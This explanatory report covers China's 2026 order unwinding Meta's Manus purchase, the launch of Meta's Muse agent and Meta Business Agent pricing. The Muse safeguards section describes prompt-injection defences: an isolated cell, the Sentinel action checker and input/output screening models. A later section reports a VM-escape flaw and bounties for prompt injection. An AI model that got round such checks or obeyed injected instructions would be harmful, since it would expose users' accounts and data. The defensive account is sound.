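The Chinese government had been investigating Meta's purchase of Manus for more than two months when Meta hired Dreamer's team in March 2026. In April China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and by September Manus was independent again.

### The investigation and the order

On 8 January, ten days after Meta announced the purchase, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine the deal with other departments. *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says* (Liao, 2026) reports that the review would cover export controls, technology trade and foreign investment. People familiar with the review said it also covered national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026). The ministry also said the government had consistently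 supported cross-border business that benefits both sides.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic research group, had explained the day before why this deal might be an exception. If Manus could build its product with Chinese engineers and the help of Chinese policy, then leave China and sell itself to an American company, other startups might do the same.

In March, newspapers reported that China was keeping two Manus executives from leaving the country. NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) identifies them as co-founders. It is unclear whether they were legally barred from leaving. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers, *The Wall Street Journal* described official advice to stay for the time being, not a formal exit ban. On 2 April, China's commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

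On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the one-line statement did not name Meta. According to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition of a Chinese AI company under review rules that took effect in 2021.

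China ordered Meta to give up a company it already owned. The deal had closed in December, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny. Many headlines said China had "blocked" the purchase, misleadingly suggesting that it was still pending.

Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026) and that it expected an appropriate resolution. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China would not let Meta keep Manus* that Meta chose not to fight the order. It had little chance to do so in China, where security review decisions cannot be appealed to a higher authority or in court. Meta could have refused to comply, but Chinese companies spend heavily on Facebook and Instagram ads to reach customers abroad, so a long dispute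 with Beijing could have cost it more than Manus was worth.

### How Chinese law could reach a company in Singapore

Manus was legally a Singaporean company when Meta bought it, but much of it began in China, according to the Chambers analysis. Xiao Hong's original company in Beijing employed the engineers who reportedly developed the early version of the agent, and Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. The Singapore company dates from about 2023, but Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore only in mid-2025, a few months before the sale.

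The NDRC acted under China's security review of foreign investment. Chambers and Zhou describe the rules, which could apply to Manus in four steps:

1. The law covers foreign investment in China made "directly or indirectly". Buying a foreign company can count as an indirect investment if the business underneath it is Chinese.
2. A buyer must report a deal in advance if it would gain control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Control can mean owning more than half the shares, or having enough influence over decisions, staff, finances or technology.
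3. Officials can examine the deal in three stages, which normally last up to 105 business days in total. They can approve it, approve it with conditions, or prohibit it because of its effect on national security.
4. If the buyer has already completed a prohibited deal, it must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation by a deadline.

The first step is the most contentious. The NDRC prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" rather than of shares in a particular company. The Chambers analysis takes this to mean that officials treated the product, technology and team as one continuous Chinese undertaking, whatever company owned them. But the order doesn't define the project or explain how the law applies to it, so this account of the officials' reasoning is an inference.

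The ministry had also listed other laws in January. China never announced that the purchase had broken any of them:

| Area of law | When it applies | Possible connection with Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Technology export | Someone transfers a listed technology abroad | Moving the agent's software to Singapore, or giving Meta access to it |
| Data transfer | Important data or personal information leaves China | Records from the company's years in China |
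| Outbound investment | A Chinese company puts money or technology into a foreign one | Anything the Beijing company contributed to the Singapore company |

Zhou thinks export control was a serious concern, because Manus had developed its algorithms and its way of coordinating several language models largely in China. But the Chambers analysis points out that the relevant entry on China's export list covers AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or China's minority languages, and Manus sold mainly to customers outside China. Public information isn't enough to establish whether any of Manus's technology was on the list.

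The data argument is also uncertain. Zhou suggests that Manus depended on large amounts of data connected to China, but the company blocked users in mainland China in 2025 and says it stores its data in the United States and Singapore.

China's order did not by itself contradict Meta's claim that it had followed the law, because a security review can prohibit a purchase for its likely effects even if the buyer has broken no rule. It is less clear whether Meta should have reported the deal before completing it. The rules required a report if the Manus project was Chinese and in a sensitive field, but Meta could answer that it had bought a Singaporean company and was ending that company's operations in China. The NDRC has not published its reasoning, and Meta has not published a detailed legal defence.

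Dylan Loh, an associate professor at Nanyang Technological University, said in NTU's summary that Beijing wanted to keep talent, technology, data and capital from leaking out of strategic fields. The Chambers analysis defends the order as protection for an industry that relies on China's engineers, infrastructure and cheap electricity. From Meta's side, the policy looks unpredictable, because even after a startup moves its headquarters and most of its staff abroad, a buyer can't know in advance how much of a Chinese connection Beijing will accept.

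Other governments make similar claims over foreign companies. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to give up TikTok's American business, almost three years after ByteDance bought the American app Musical.ly, which it merged into TikTok. In 2025 the US Treasury also looked into Benchmark's investment in Manus under rules on American funding of Chinese AI, though concern in Washington largely faded after Manus moved to Singapore.

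But TikTok had users, data and operations in the United States, which gave the American government a clearer connection to the company than China had to Manus after Manus moved. American officials also explained their concerns about TikTok, and the company could challenge a later law against it up to the Supreme Court, where it lost. The NDRC gave Meta no reasons and no chance to appeal.

### How Meta and Manus separated

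Meta first had to cut off access between the two companies. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June. Meta also stopped its own employees from using Manus tools at work, according to the investment research site Sacra. These restrictions don't remove information the companies have already shared.

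Manus's staff were easier to separate from Meta because the companies had not fully merged. Some had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, according to Catenaa, a little-known news site, but Manus still had its own management, app and subscriptions. In February it launched an agent on Telegram, which competes with Meta's WhatsApp.

Customer records took longer, because people were using them. On 11 August Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that the company would soon be independent and would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired it. Someone affected by the notice who had made one report with Manus in November and another in February would keep the first but lose the second without a backup. The timetable, in Singapore time, was:

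- **11 August to 7:59 a.m. on 23 August:** affected users could back up their data, and Manus did not charge them.
- **8:00 a.m. on 23 August to the end of 24 August:** Manus deleted the data, and these users could not open their accounts.
- **From 8:00 a.m. on 25 August:** they could upload their backups and carry on.

The deadline for saving data fell on the evening of 22 August in New York, so the last day Stanciuc gives, 24 August, is too late. Anyone who created new work after making a backup had to back up again. Manus had no email address for people who had joined with an Apple or Facebook account, so they could learn about the deletion only from a notice in the app.

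Manus deleted data and then let users put it back, which seems strange. It attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", without naming them, and said there had been no security breach. The rules may have prevented Manus, while Meta owned it, from handing certain customers' records to the new owners, but allowed the customers to supply their own copies. Manus did not explain this or say how many people were affected.

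The Chambers analysis says companies probably can't completely delete shared data or reverse the merging of teams and systems. Meta's engineers may also remember how Manus solved a problem, even if they no longer have its code. Neither company has published the terms of the separation, so it is unclear what Meta had to destroy or promise not to use.

### The buyback and Manus's new owners

Meta also needed a buyer. It had already paid the earlier shareholders, and investment funds usually pass such money on to their own investors, so the shareholders could not simply return it in exchange for their shares. Catenaa reported that Xiao and the other two founders were considering buying the company back at a valuation of $2 billion. They would raise about $1 billion from outsiders and cover any gap with their own money.

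By 18 June the plan had changed. Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* cited a report by The Information that Manus's early Chinese backers planned to buy the company for $2 billion. They included the technology company Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund. In July, The Standard's *Tencent in talks to become AI start up Manus largest shareholder* put the price at at least $2 billion.

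Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported on 12 August that the investors had bought Manus for $2 billion. A person close to Manus told Caixin that Tencent had taken over the stake once held by Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, and now held the largest stake. According to the Chinese news site DoNews, the *Financial Times* had reported in July that under the deal's terms Tencent would not control Manus, which would remain a separate Singapore company.

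Reports differ on what Meta paid in December, so it may not have recovered all its money. Reuters repeats The Information's account that the two prices were the same. Other reports put the original price as high as $2.5 billion or $3 billion, which would imply a loss of $500 million or more. The higher figures might include payments promised to staff who stayed, some of which Meta may never have had to make. Neither company has confirmed either price.

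Even at $2 billion, the buyers got a good price. The Information put Manus's revenue run rate at between $400 million and $500 million in June, more than three times the $125 million that Manus had announced before its sale to Meta. The buyers therefore paid four or five times the run rate, whereas Meta had paid at least sixteen times. Meta had little power to hold out for more because the sale was forced, and the order limited who could buy.

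On 1 September, Manus formally resumed independent operations and said that its founding team would continue to lead it. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by the private equity firm Boyu Capital, with Tencent among the investors. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) takes the $4 billion figure from an earlier Bloomberg report. Even if that figure includes the new money, the existing shares had risen in value by about three-quarters since the buyback.

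Manus's long-term base is less certain. The Information reported in June that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China to prepare for a stock market listing in Hong Kong. The July report said the company would stay in Singapore, and in September Manus did not mention any change of structure.

Manus also released Manus 2.0, a new version of its agent, on 28 September, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Users can give each agent its own computer, email address, phone number and digital wallet. Deutscher writes that they can also set up a message board where their agents work together. Unlike Moltbook, which put strangers' agents on a public board, the Manus board connects agents belonging to the same user.

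### What Meta lost and what it could keep

Meta lost a working agent, about 100 people who knew how to build and sell it, and a fast-growing group of paying customers. It also lost the technology that Zuckerberg had planned in January to add to Meta's advertising tools.

Meta got back most or all of the purchase price and could keep whatever general experience its staff had gained from working with Manus. The order did not affect Moltbook or the Dreamer team, so Meta still had people to build an agent. It also no longer had to rely on a competitor's model to run one, because it had released its own language model, Muse Spark, in April.

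Deutscher writes that Meta stepped up its own work on agents after the Manus deal collapsed, and that this work produced the Muse app. He cites no statement from Meta or account from inside the company to support the connection. A month before the order, Meta had hired Dreamer's team to work on agents, so at least part of the effort was already under way. China's investigation was public by then, and Meta may have wanted a replacement in case it lost Manus, but no available source shows that the investigation or the order changed its plans.

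## From Hatch to Muse: Meta's personal agent, April to December 2026

On 8 April 2026, nineteen days before China ordered Meta to give up Manus, Meta released Muse Spark, the first language model from Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Five months later it launched Muse, a personal agent that runs on the model. This product makes it possible to check some of the explanations commentators gave for the Moltbook deal in March.

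### Muse Spark and the reports about Hatch

According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Muse Spark was Meta's first new model in a year. It can reason through a problem at length, use tools and coordinate several agents. It led on some tests of health questions and image handling but fell short in coding and agentic work, a drawback for a model that had to run an agent. Meta had let others download Llama but kept Muse Spark closed.

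Version 1.1 followed in July and version 1.3 on 2 September. Meta said the September update was significantly better at coding and agentic tasks, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Alexandr Wang, the head of MSL, called it "very competitive with frontier models" and said the improvements would help with products such as personal agents.

By then reporters had been writing about such an agent for months. On 5 May The Information, citing people familiar with the work, reported that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw, known inside the company as Hatch, and a separate shopping tool for Instagram. According to Claw Times, the *Financial Times* described a highly personalised assistant for Meta's more than three billion users. Claw Times also repeats The Information's report that Meta aimed to finish internal testing by the end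 of June. On 24 August The Information reported, citing internal documents, that the launch would come within several weeks, and Meta launched the agent fifteen days later.

So Meta was imitating OpenClaw, whose creator had gone to OpenAI in February. An OpenClaw agent can do damage by mistake. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, had described on X how one deleted her files after she gave it access to her email. A version for ordinary people would have to be easier to set up and harder to misuse.

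Meta started work on the agent well before the May reports. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), an MSL vice president writes that staff had worked on the agent and used it themselves "since early 2026". Muse Spark was probably still unreleased then, so the first versions likely ran on a test version of it or on another company's model.

### The aim Zuckerberg stated in August

On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, "The Future Is for Everyone". He predicted that everyone would have a capable personal agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". The agent would work around the clock on its owner's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, contrasted this domestic agent with those that other AI companies were selling to automate office work.

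Zuckerberg now described his "personal superintelligence" as a personal agent, and the essay is the clearest public statement of what he wanted. Critics derided it as fantastical, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press report. The passages the report quotes are about an agent and its owner, and do not mention agents dealing with one another, the subject of Vishal Shah's internal post about Moltbook.

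### How Muse carries out a task

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Suppose a user needs waterproof hiking boots for less than $150 before a trip. Going by Meta's *Introducing Muse* and Sheasha's account, the purchase would work like this:

1. The user describes the goal in a message, either in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp.
2. Muse makes a plan and begins work. It can start helper agents to look at several shops at once, and it carries on after the user closes the app.
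3. Muse works on a virtual computer, or virtual machine, that Meta's cloud sets aside for that user. It opens shops' pages in a browser, compares the boots and fills in an order form. The user can watch the browser.
4. A second agent, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.
5. The user approves the purchase. Muse also asks before it sends an email.
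6. Link, a payment service from Stripe, creates a card number that works only once. The shop charges that number, so neither the shop nor Muse sees the user's real card.

Link's protections cover lost or damaged goods and free returns on eligible purchases. They partly settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, but they help more with goods that are easy to return, such as boots, than with custom orders, such as a cake.

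#### The safeguards

Meta designed Muse assuming that some prompt injection attempts will succeed. Sheasha describes two separate areas on each virtual machine. Muse and the files it works on are in one, which Sheasha calls a cell. Passwords and the safety services are outside the cell, where a manipulated agent can't read or change them. Muse can log in with a stored password without seeing it. Separate models check the main language model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

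Muse's design is much closer than Moltbook's to the "secure" experience that Meta promised when it bought the site.

Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and they can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. Requests for approval reach the user without passing through the language model, so their wording can't be changed by hidden instructions that Muse has mistakenly followed. Muse also keeps a record of what it has done and what it plans to do.

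Sentinel can enforce permissions, but, like the spending limit in the birthday cake example, it can't stop Muse from recommending the wrong product within the user's budget. The user still has to judge each purchase, and frequent approval requests make that harder. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start doing it by reflex, so Muse performs low-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorised them.

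#### Prices and limits

Muse is free for light use, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Wang said the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users and that the subscriptions help pay for computing.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that free users get up to 100 million tokens a week. That is about 55 times the average Manus had used on each of its virtual computers, so a free user could complete many long jobs. Meta may also spend a lot on free users as a result.

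Only adults can use Muse, which was at first available only in the United States. Meta opened it in Australia in November and in the European Union on 7 December, about two weeks after the United Kingdom. It had also launched in Canada by then, as Vegvari (2026) notes in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*.

Other companies set limits too. Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has made it clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Muse can't book a table at a restaurant that takes reservations only through a service that bans agents.

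### Instagram, Facebook and the advertising promise

Muse comes with ready-made links, called connectors, to Instagram, Facebook and outside services such as email and calendars. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. It then suggests a dinner party menu, taking friends' dietary restrictions into account, and sends the invitations.

This is close to the cross-app agent that some commentators had expected in March. Muse keeps one memory for each user and can draw on Instagram and Facebook, but users have to connect those apps themselves, and many may not. Users can also talk to Muse in WhatsApp, though Meta's launch post does not describe it reading their other WhatsApp chats.

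Meta promises that Muse "doesn't share a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its advertising systems, and Muse carries no ads. But when Muse opens a saved video or sends a message on Instagram, Instagram may record this the way it records the user's own activity, and Meta does not explain in its launch post whether its ads can draw on those records.

Meta's rules forbid staff from looking inside a user's virtual machine, but the design does not make it impossible. David Singleton, a vice president at MSL, conceded this to *Wired*, according to SiliconANGLE. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, calls the promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". By default, Meta can also use what people ask its models, although users can opt out of having their interactions train those models.

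Meta responded by promising a second version, Muse Confidential VM, for "later this year". It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not open it. As of 7 December, there was no sign that Meta had released it.

Encrypting the virtual machine alone may not keep a conversation entirely from Meta, because the language model runs elsewhere. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse sends limited data out of the machine for the model to process. Meta would also have to protect the text on the servers that run the model, and the launch post does not explain how it would do that.

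Even with perfect secrecy, Muse might not serve its user's interests when it shops. Wang told Axios that Meta was exploring commerce as a way to make money from Muse. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, saw a possible conflict of interest, because an agent that works well ends up "standing between you and everything you buy". Commissions from sellers could create the same conflict as the paid placement in the birthday cake example, even if Muse never showed an ad. As of early December, no test had shown Muse steering anyone's purchases.

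### Users and early tests

Muse soon became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had 2.5 million downloads by 23 September. In December Reuters still reported only "millions of downloads", according to *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026). Download counts don't show how many people kept using the app, and they leave out people who use Muse only through the web, so it is hard to tell how many people used Muse regularly.

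Meta added more ways to reach the agent. A Mac version and further connectors arrived in September. In November Muse moved into a sidebar with 200,000 users for Google's Chrome browser, as Constantin reports in *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* (2026). On 3 December Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a pocket-sized device for talking to the agent, for $299 in the United States, according to *Muse Charm launches in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026).

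Reviewers disagreed about whether Muse was useful. Lenny's Newsletter, which covers technology products, tried it on calendar management, personal goals, shopping in the browser and a morning newsletter for the family. According to a summary in ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), the newsletter concluded that the agent "gets consumer UX right", meaning that it is pleasant and easy to use. That verdict doesn't measure how often Muse completes a job correctly. Moore (2026) argued in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* that Muse's designers "don't do real work".

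The Japanese site XenoSpectrum, in *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), reports that an independent inspection of the virtual machine found two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage, roughly the resources of a modest laptop. XenoSpectrum cautions that these figures describe the workspace, not the model's intelligence, and that Meta has not guaranteed them to every user. It adds that the browser may run outside the user's virtual machine, and that files persist although the same machine does not run continuously. Meta's phrase "dedicated computer" is therefore a simplification.

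### Security flaws, human callers and other people's data

The most serious criticism concerned security. In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws, and at least one could have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and reach Meta's internal databases. Koebler (2026) reported this for 404 Media in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, citing internal posts, security documents and an anonymous Meta source. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

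The source said that Meta had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

Three named executives described the rush in an internal post on 18 September, which is good evidence that it happened, but the prediction of a breach comes from one unnamed person. Koebler notes that a late security push is not unusual before a major launch, and the report concerns what an attacker could have done, not an actual theft of data. The executives wrote that the work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched twelve days after that start date, so some of that work may have continued while the public was already using it.

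Outside researchers found further problems after the launch. *Meta Muse* (Eston, 2026), a security podcast, discussed one report of a flaw that could expose the tokens Muse uses to enter connected accounts. Meta pays people who report such flaws privately, with a top reward of $300,000 and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

Muse makes phone calls for its users, for example to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. In September Reuters reported that Meta was testing a "human concierge", in which contractors placed some of these calls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). Meta had switched the option on for half of its employees, who could opt out. Some employees warned that sensitive information might reach the contractors by accident.

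Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said that staff feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". The internal posts describe a trial among employees, so they don't show that contractors were calling on behalf of the public. But the trial shows a limit of Meta's privacy argument. A virtual machine keeps other software away from a user's data, but it doesn't protect that data from a person who has to know the user's name and the reason for an appointment.

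Stanciuc also recalls M, an assistant that Facebook began testing in Messenger in 2015 with human helpers. Facebook closed it in 2018, having never automated more than about 30% of the work.

People who never signed up for Muse have the least control over it. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) argued that the agent threatens the privacy of anybody on the edge of a user's life. In Meta's dinner party example, a friend's dietary restriction may reveal an illness or a religion, and the friend has not agreed to let Muse store it. The user can tell Muse to forget the information or disconnect the email account it came from, but Meta's launch post describes no such control for the friend.

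*Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that privacy concerns continued when Muse reached Europe. *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that users there decide separately what Muse may read, whether Meta may use their conversations to improve its models, and whether Muse may send a particular email or make a particular purchase.

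### What Muse has in common with Manus, Dreamer and Moltbook

Much of Muse resembles products whose makers Meta had bought or hired:

| Part of Muse | Similar product | Evidence that its team contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A virtual computer on which the agent finishes long jobs | Manus, and to some extent Dreamer | None for Manus |
| One agent that manages permissions and builds its own tools | Dreamer's Sidekick | A Dreamer founder holds a senior job connected with Muse |
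| Work that continues in the background | Manus, Dreamer and the OpenClaw agents on Moltbook | None specific to this feature |
| A register of agents and their owners | Moltbook | Muse has no known equivalent |

The strongest documented link is to Dreamer. By September, Dreamer co-founder David Singleton was MSL's vice president of engineering for consumer products, and he explained Muse's security to the press. Companies normally give that task to someone who knows the product well and has some responsibility for it. But his public role doesn't show which parts he or his former colleagues designed, or whether Muse contains any of Dreamer's code, which Meta had licensed.

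The designs do resemble each other. Muse can write its own connectors to other services, much as the Sidekick wrote new apps. But the Sidekick also checked permissions, while Meta gave that job to Sentinel, which the main agent can't override.

No source describes a contribution by the Manus team. Meta's engineers could have learned from the Manus agent during the months Meta owned the company, but they could equally have learned from OpenClaw or the many other agents that work this way. Using Manus's code after China's order would also have been risky.

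Sheasha's dates count against Deutscher's suggestion that the collapse of the Manus deal led to Muse. Meta's staff were using an early version months before the launch, probably before the order of 27 April. If "early 2026" means the first quarter, the loss of Manus can't have started the project, though it may have made it more urgent. The dates also suggest that work on Muse began before Dreamer's team arrived in late March, or at about the same time.

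The evidence that Moltbook contributed to Muse is even weaker. The accounts of Muse's launch do not name Matt Schlicht or Ben Parr, and Meta does not credit Moltbook in its launch post. The founders may have worked on Muse without public credit, as most engineers do. Muse draws on OpenClaw, but that isn't evidence of their involvement, because they did not write OpenClaw.

#### Can one person's Muse deal with another's?

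Meta's launch post describes no way for one person's Muse to look up another's, confirm who owns it or open a conversation with it. Meta says there that each Muse runs on a computer "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". Sheasha mentions "swarms of subagents" and coordination between agents, but these agents all work for the same user. By early December, Meta had added new countries, devices and connected services, but no report describes a directory of Muses.

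The isolation is a security measure and would not prevent Meta from adding such a feature. Sentinel already controls what leaves each machine, so Meta could let it pass messages between two users who both agreed.

Two Muses can probably end up emailing each other by accident. If Maya's Muse emails five friends to ask which evening suits them, and one friend has a Muse that reads email, that agent could check the friend's calendar and draft a reply for the friend to approve. Maya's Muse would then read the answer. The agents would be communicating through ordinary email addresses, as two people do, and neither would have a reliable way to check whether the other was an agent or what its owner had authorised it to accept.

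The idea that personal agents should learn from one another is much older than Moltbook. Azhar quotes the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 that an agent gains competence from its user "as well as from agents assisting other users". Muse, as Meta launched it, learns only from its user. It can negotiate with a car buyer or a phone company on its owner's behalf, but it has no known counterpart to the registry of verified agents that Shah praised in March.

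## Meta's agents for merchants and developers, September to November 2026

In its March statement about Moltbook, Meta promised agents that would work for "people and businesses". Muse is the agent for people. In June 2026 Meta released one for businesses, Meta Business Agent, which answers customers and makes sales for merchants in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. In the autumn Meta began charging for more of the messages merchants send, bought the startups Stilla and Conductor, and described a way for a shopper's agent to deal with a merchant's agent.

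### How Meta Business Agent works

Meta was working on such agents long before it bought Moltbook. It had tested them since October 2024 in India, Mexico and Brazil under the name "Business AI", according to Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger*. In Meta's (2025) transcript of its October 2025 investor call, Zuckerberg said he expected them to help "tens of millions of businesses" handle their chats.

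In its launch post, Meta (2026) says that a business can set up its agent in minutes. Larger companies use a separate Business Agent Platform, for which Meta (2026) also publishes technical instructions. A merchant supplies:

- facts about the business, from a product catalogue, a list of common questions, web pages or files
- "skills", which set the agent's tone and priorities
- connections to the merchant's own systems, such as a Shopify store, so that the agent can look up an order or book an appointment

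Once a merchant switches the agent on for a WhatsApp number, it answers every customer first. According to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users*, the merchant's own software stays on standby and can take over the conversation. The merchant decides which events bring in a staff member. The agent can also give the owner a morning summary of overnight chats, though Meta at first offered this only to selected businesses.

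Meta does not offer the platform to businesses in finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, non-prescription drugs or marriage matchmaking.

### What merchants pay

Meta gave the agent away until 1 August. In its price rules, Meta (2026) works through an example in which a shop reminds a customer about something left in an online basket. The customer asks whether it comes in a small, then whether it comes in white, and Business Agent answers both questions. The customer is ready to pay but has an expired card, so the agent hands the chat to an employee. The shop then confirms the order. It has sent five messages:

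| Message from the shop | Who or what writes it | How Meta charges |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder about the basket | The shop, from a template | Per message, as before |
| Answer about the size | Business Agent | By tokens, since 1 August |
| Answer about the colour | Business Agent | By tokens, since 1 August |
| Help with the expired card | An employee | Per message, since 1 October |
| Order confirmation | The shop, from a template | Per message, since 1 October |

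The same conversation therefore brought Meta one payment in July, three in August and five in October.

The rate is $2 per million tokens worldwide. One reply typically uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, so it costs the merchant 4 or 5 cents. An answer such as "We open at nine" is only a few tokens long, so nearly all of those tokens must be text that the model processes before answering, such as the merchant's instructions and the earlier messages. Meta estimates that a simple enquiry takes four replies and costs 16 to 20 cents, while talking a customer through assembling a product takes ten replies and costs 40 to 50 cents.

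A merchant can use another company's AI instead, but since October Meta has charged for delivering those replies too. For 1,000 replies in Brazil, Meta puts the total at $40 to $50 with Business Agent, about $97 with an advanced outside model and about $27 with a simpler one. By Meta's figures, a shop that gets only easy questions could pay less by using a simpler outside model.

ContentGrip's *Meta’s AI agent for WhatsApp Business is now available globally* reports that Meta planned to include the agent in paid WhatsApp Business subscriptions for smaller businesses and keep token pricing for larger companies.

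Because Meta charges by the token, it earns more from an agent that needs ten replies than from one that needs four. Zuckerberg wants to change this. On the July investor call, he said he expected more of these products to work like Meta's ads, so that "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them" (Meta, 2026). Meta would then have to decide which sales the agent had caused. A customer may tap an ad, chat with the agent and buy a week later, and Meta already charges for both the ad and the agent's replies.

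### Adoption and revenue

According to Belcourt, a site that summarises investor calls, Meta's business agents were holding more than 10 million conversations a week by the company's April call, ten times as many as before. In July Zuckerberg said that more than a million businesses were using the agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. Meta had given almost the same number at the launch in June, so the two figures can't show how fast use grew between June and July. A million is a small part of the "hundreds of millions of small businesses" that Zuckerberg said use Meta's platforms.

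At 10 million conversations a week, the agents could have brought in only a little money. If merchants paid the price of a simple enquiry for each conversation, Meta would receive about $1.6 million to $2 million a week, or up to roughly $100 million a year, which is about 0.05% of its 2025 revenue. The real figure could be higher, because use may have kept growing after April, or lower, because some merchants probably left when the free period ended.

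Business messaging as a whole earns much more. In the second quarter of 2026, the apps' non-ad revenue reached $1 billion for the first time, up 73% from a year earlier. Finance chief Susan Li attributed the growth mainly to paid messages on WhatsApp and to subscriptions.

Advertising also grew, so Meta remained as dependent on it as before. In the third quarter, ads brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is 97.6%, the same share as in 2025. The remaining $1.54 billion includes sales of headsets and smart glasses, but not the charges that began on 1 October, after the quarter ended.

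Li's main example of a satisfied merchant was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Customers can choose a car and pay for it in one WhatsApp chat with Movida's agent, and returning customers can book in as few as three messages. Movida reported that daily bookings through WhatsApp over one month were 44% higher than a year earlier, and that the agent had resolved 85% of conversations without human help.

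These results come from one customer that Meta chose to present. Some of the extra bookings may have come from people who would otherwise have used Movida's website, or from growth the company would have had anyway. Still, the agent was completing whole transactions, not just answering questions about opening hours.

### The purchase of Stilla

On 9 September, the day after Muse launched, Axios reported that Meta had acquired Stilla, a Swedish AI startup. Meta planned to use Stilla's team and technology to develop its agents for businesses, according to MediaPost's *Meta Acquires Swedish AI Startup To Boost Automated Business Messaging* (2026). MediaPost took the news from Axios, so its article does not independently confirm the report. MediaPost presented the purchase as part of an effort to earn money sooner from agents that were costing Meta billions.

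Meta was already selling an agent for merchants, and Stilla's staff were to help improve what it offered businesses. That purpose is more specific than anything Meta said publicly about Moltbook. It is unclear how much of Stilla's own technology Meta has used since.

### The Instagram shopping agent and purchases through Muse

In May, The Information reported that Meta was building two agents for consumers, the one that became Muse and a shopping tool for Instagram. Muse came out in September. By early December, there was no public sign that Meta had released the Instagram tool. Meta may have delayed it, dropped it or moved its functions into Muse. Business Agent also works in Instagram messages, but it acts for the merchant.

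Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports figures that Zuckerberg gave investors on 21 October. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it daily. That is about 2.5 million daily users, which is a better measure of regular use than the earlier download counts. Shopping was the most common task, and the average purchase was more than $200. Purchases in the first week exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits.

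Zuckerberg now plans to charge a business when Muse helps it complete a sale. He said Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user, and he expected Muse to earn more.

Osmonbekov gives no rate for the fee. At 2%, a user would have to make 75 purchases of $200 a year to bring Meta $300. At 5%, it would take 30. Some early users may shop that often, but many people wouldn't, so Muse would probably also need income from subscriptions or a higher fee.

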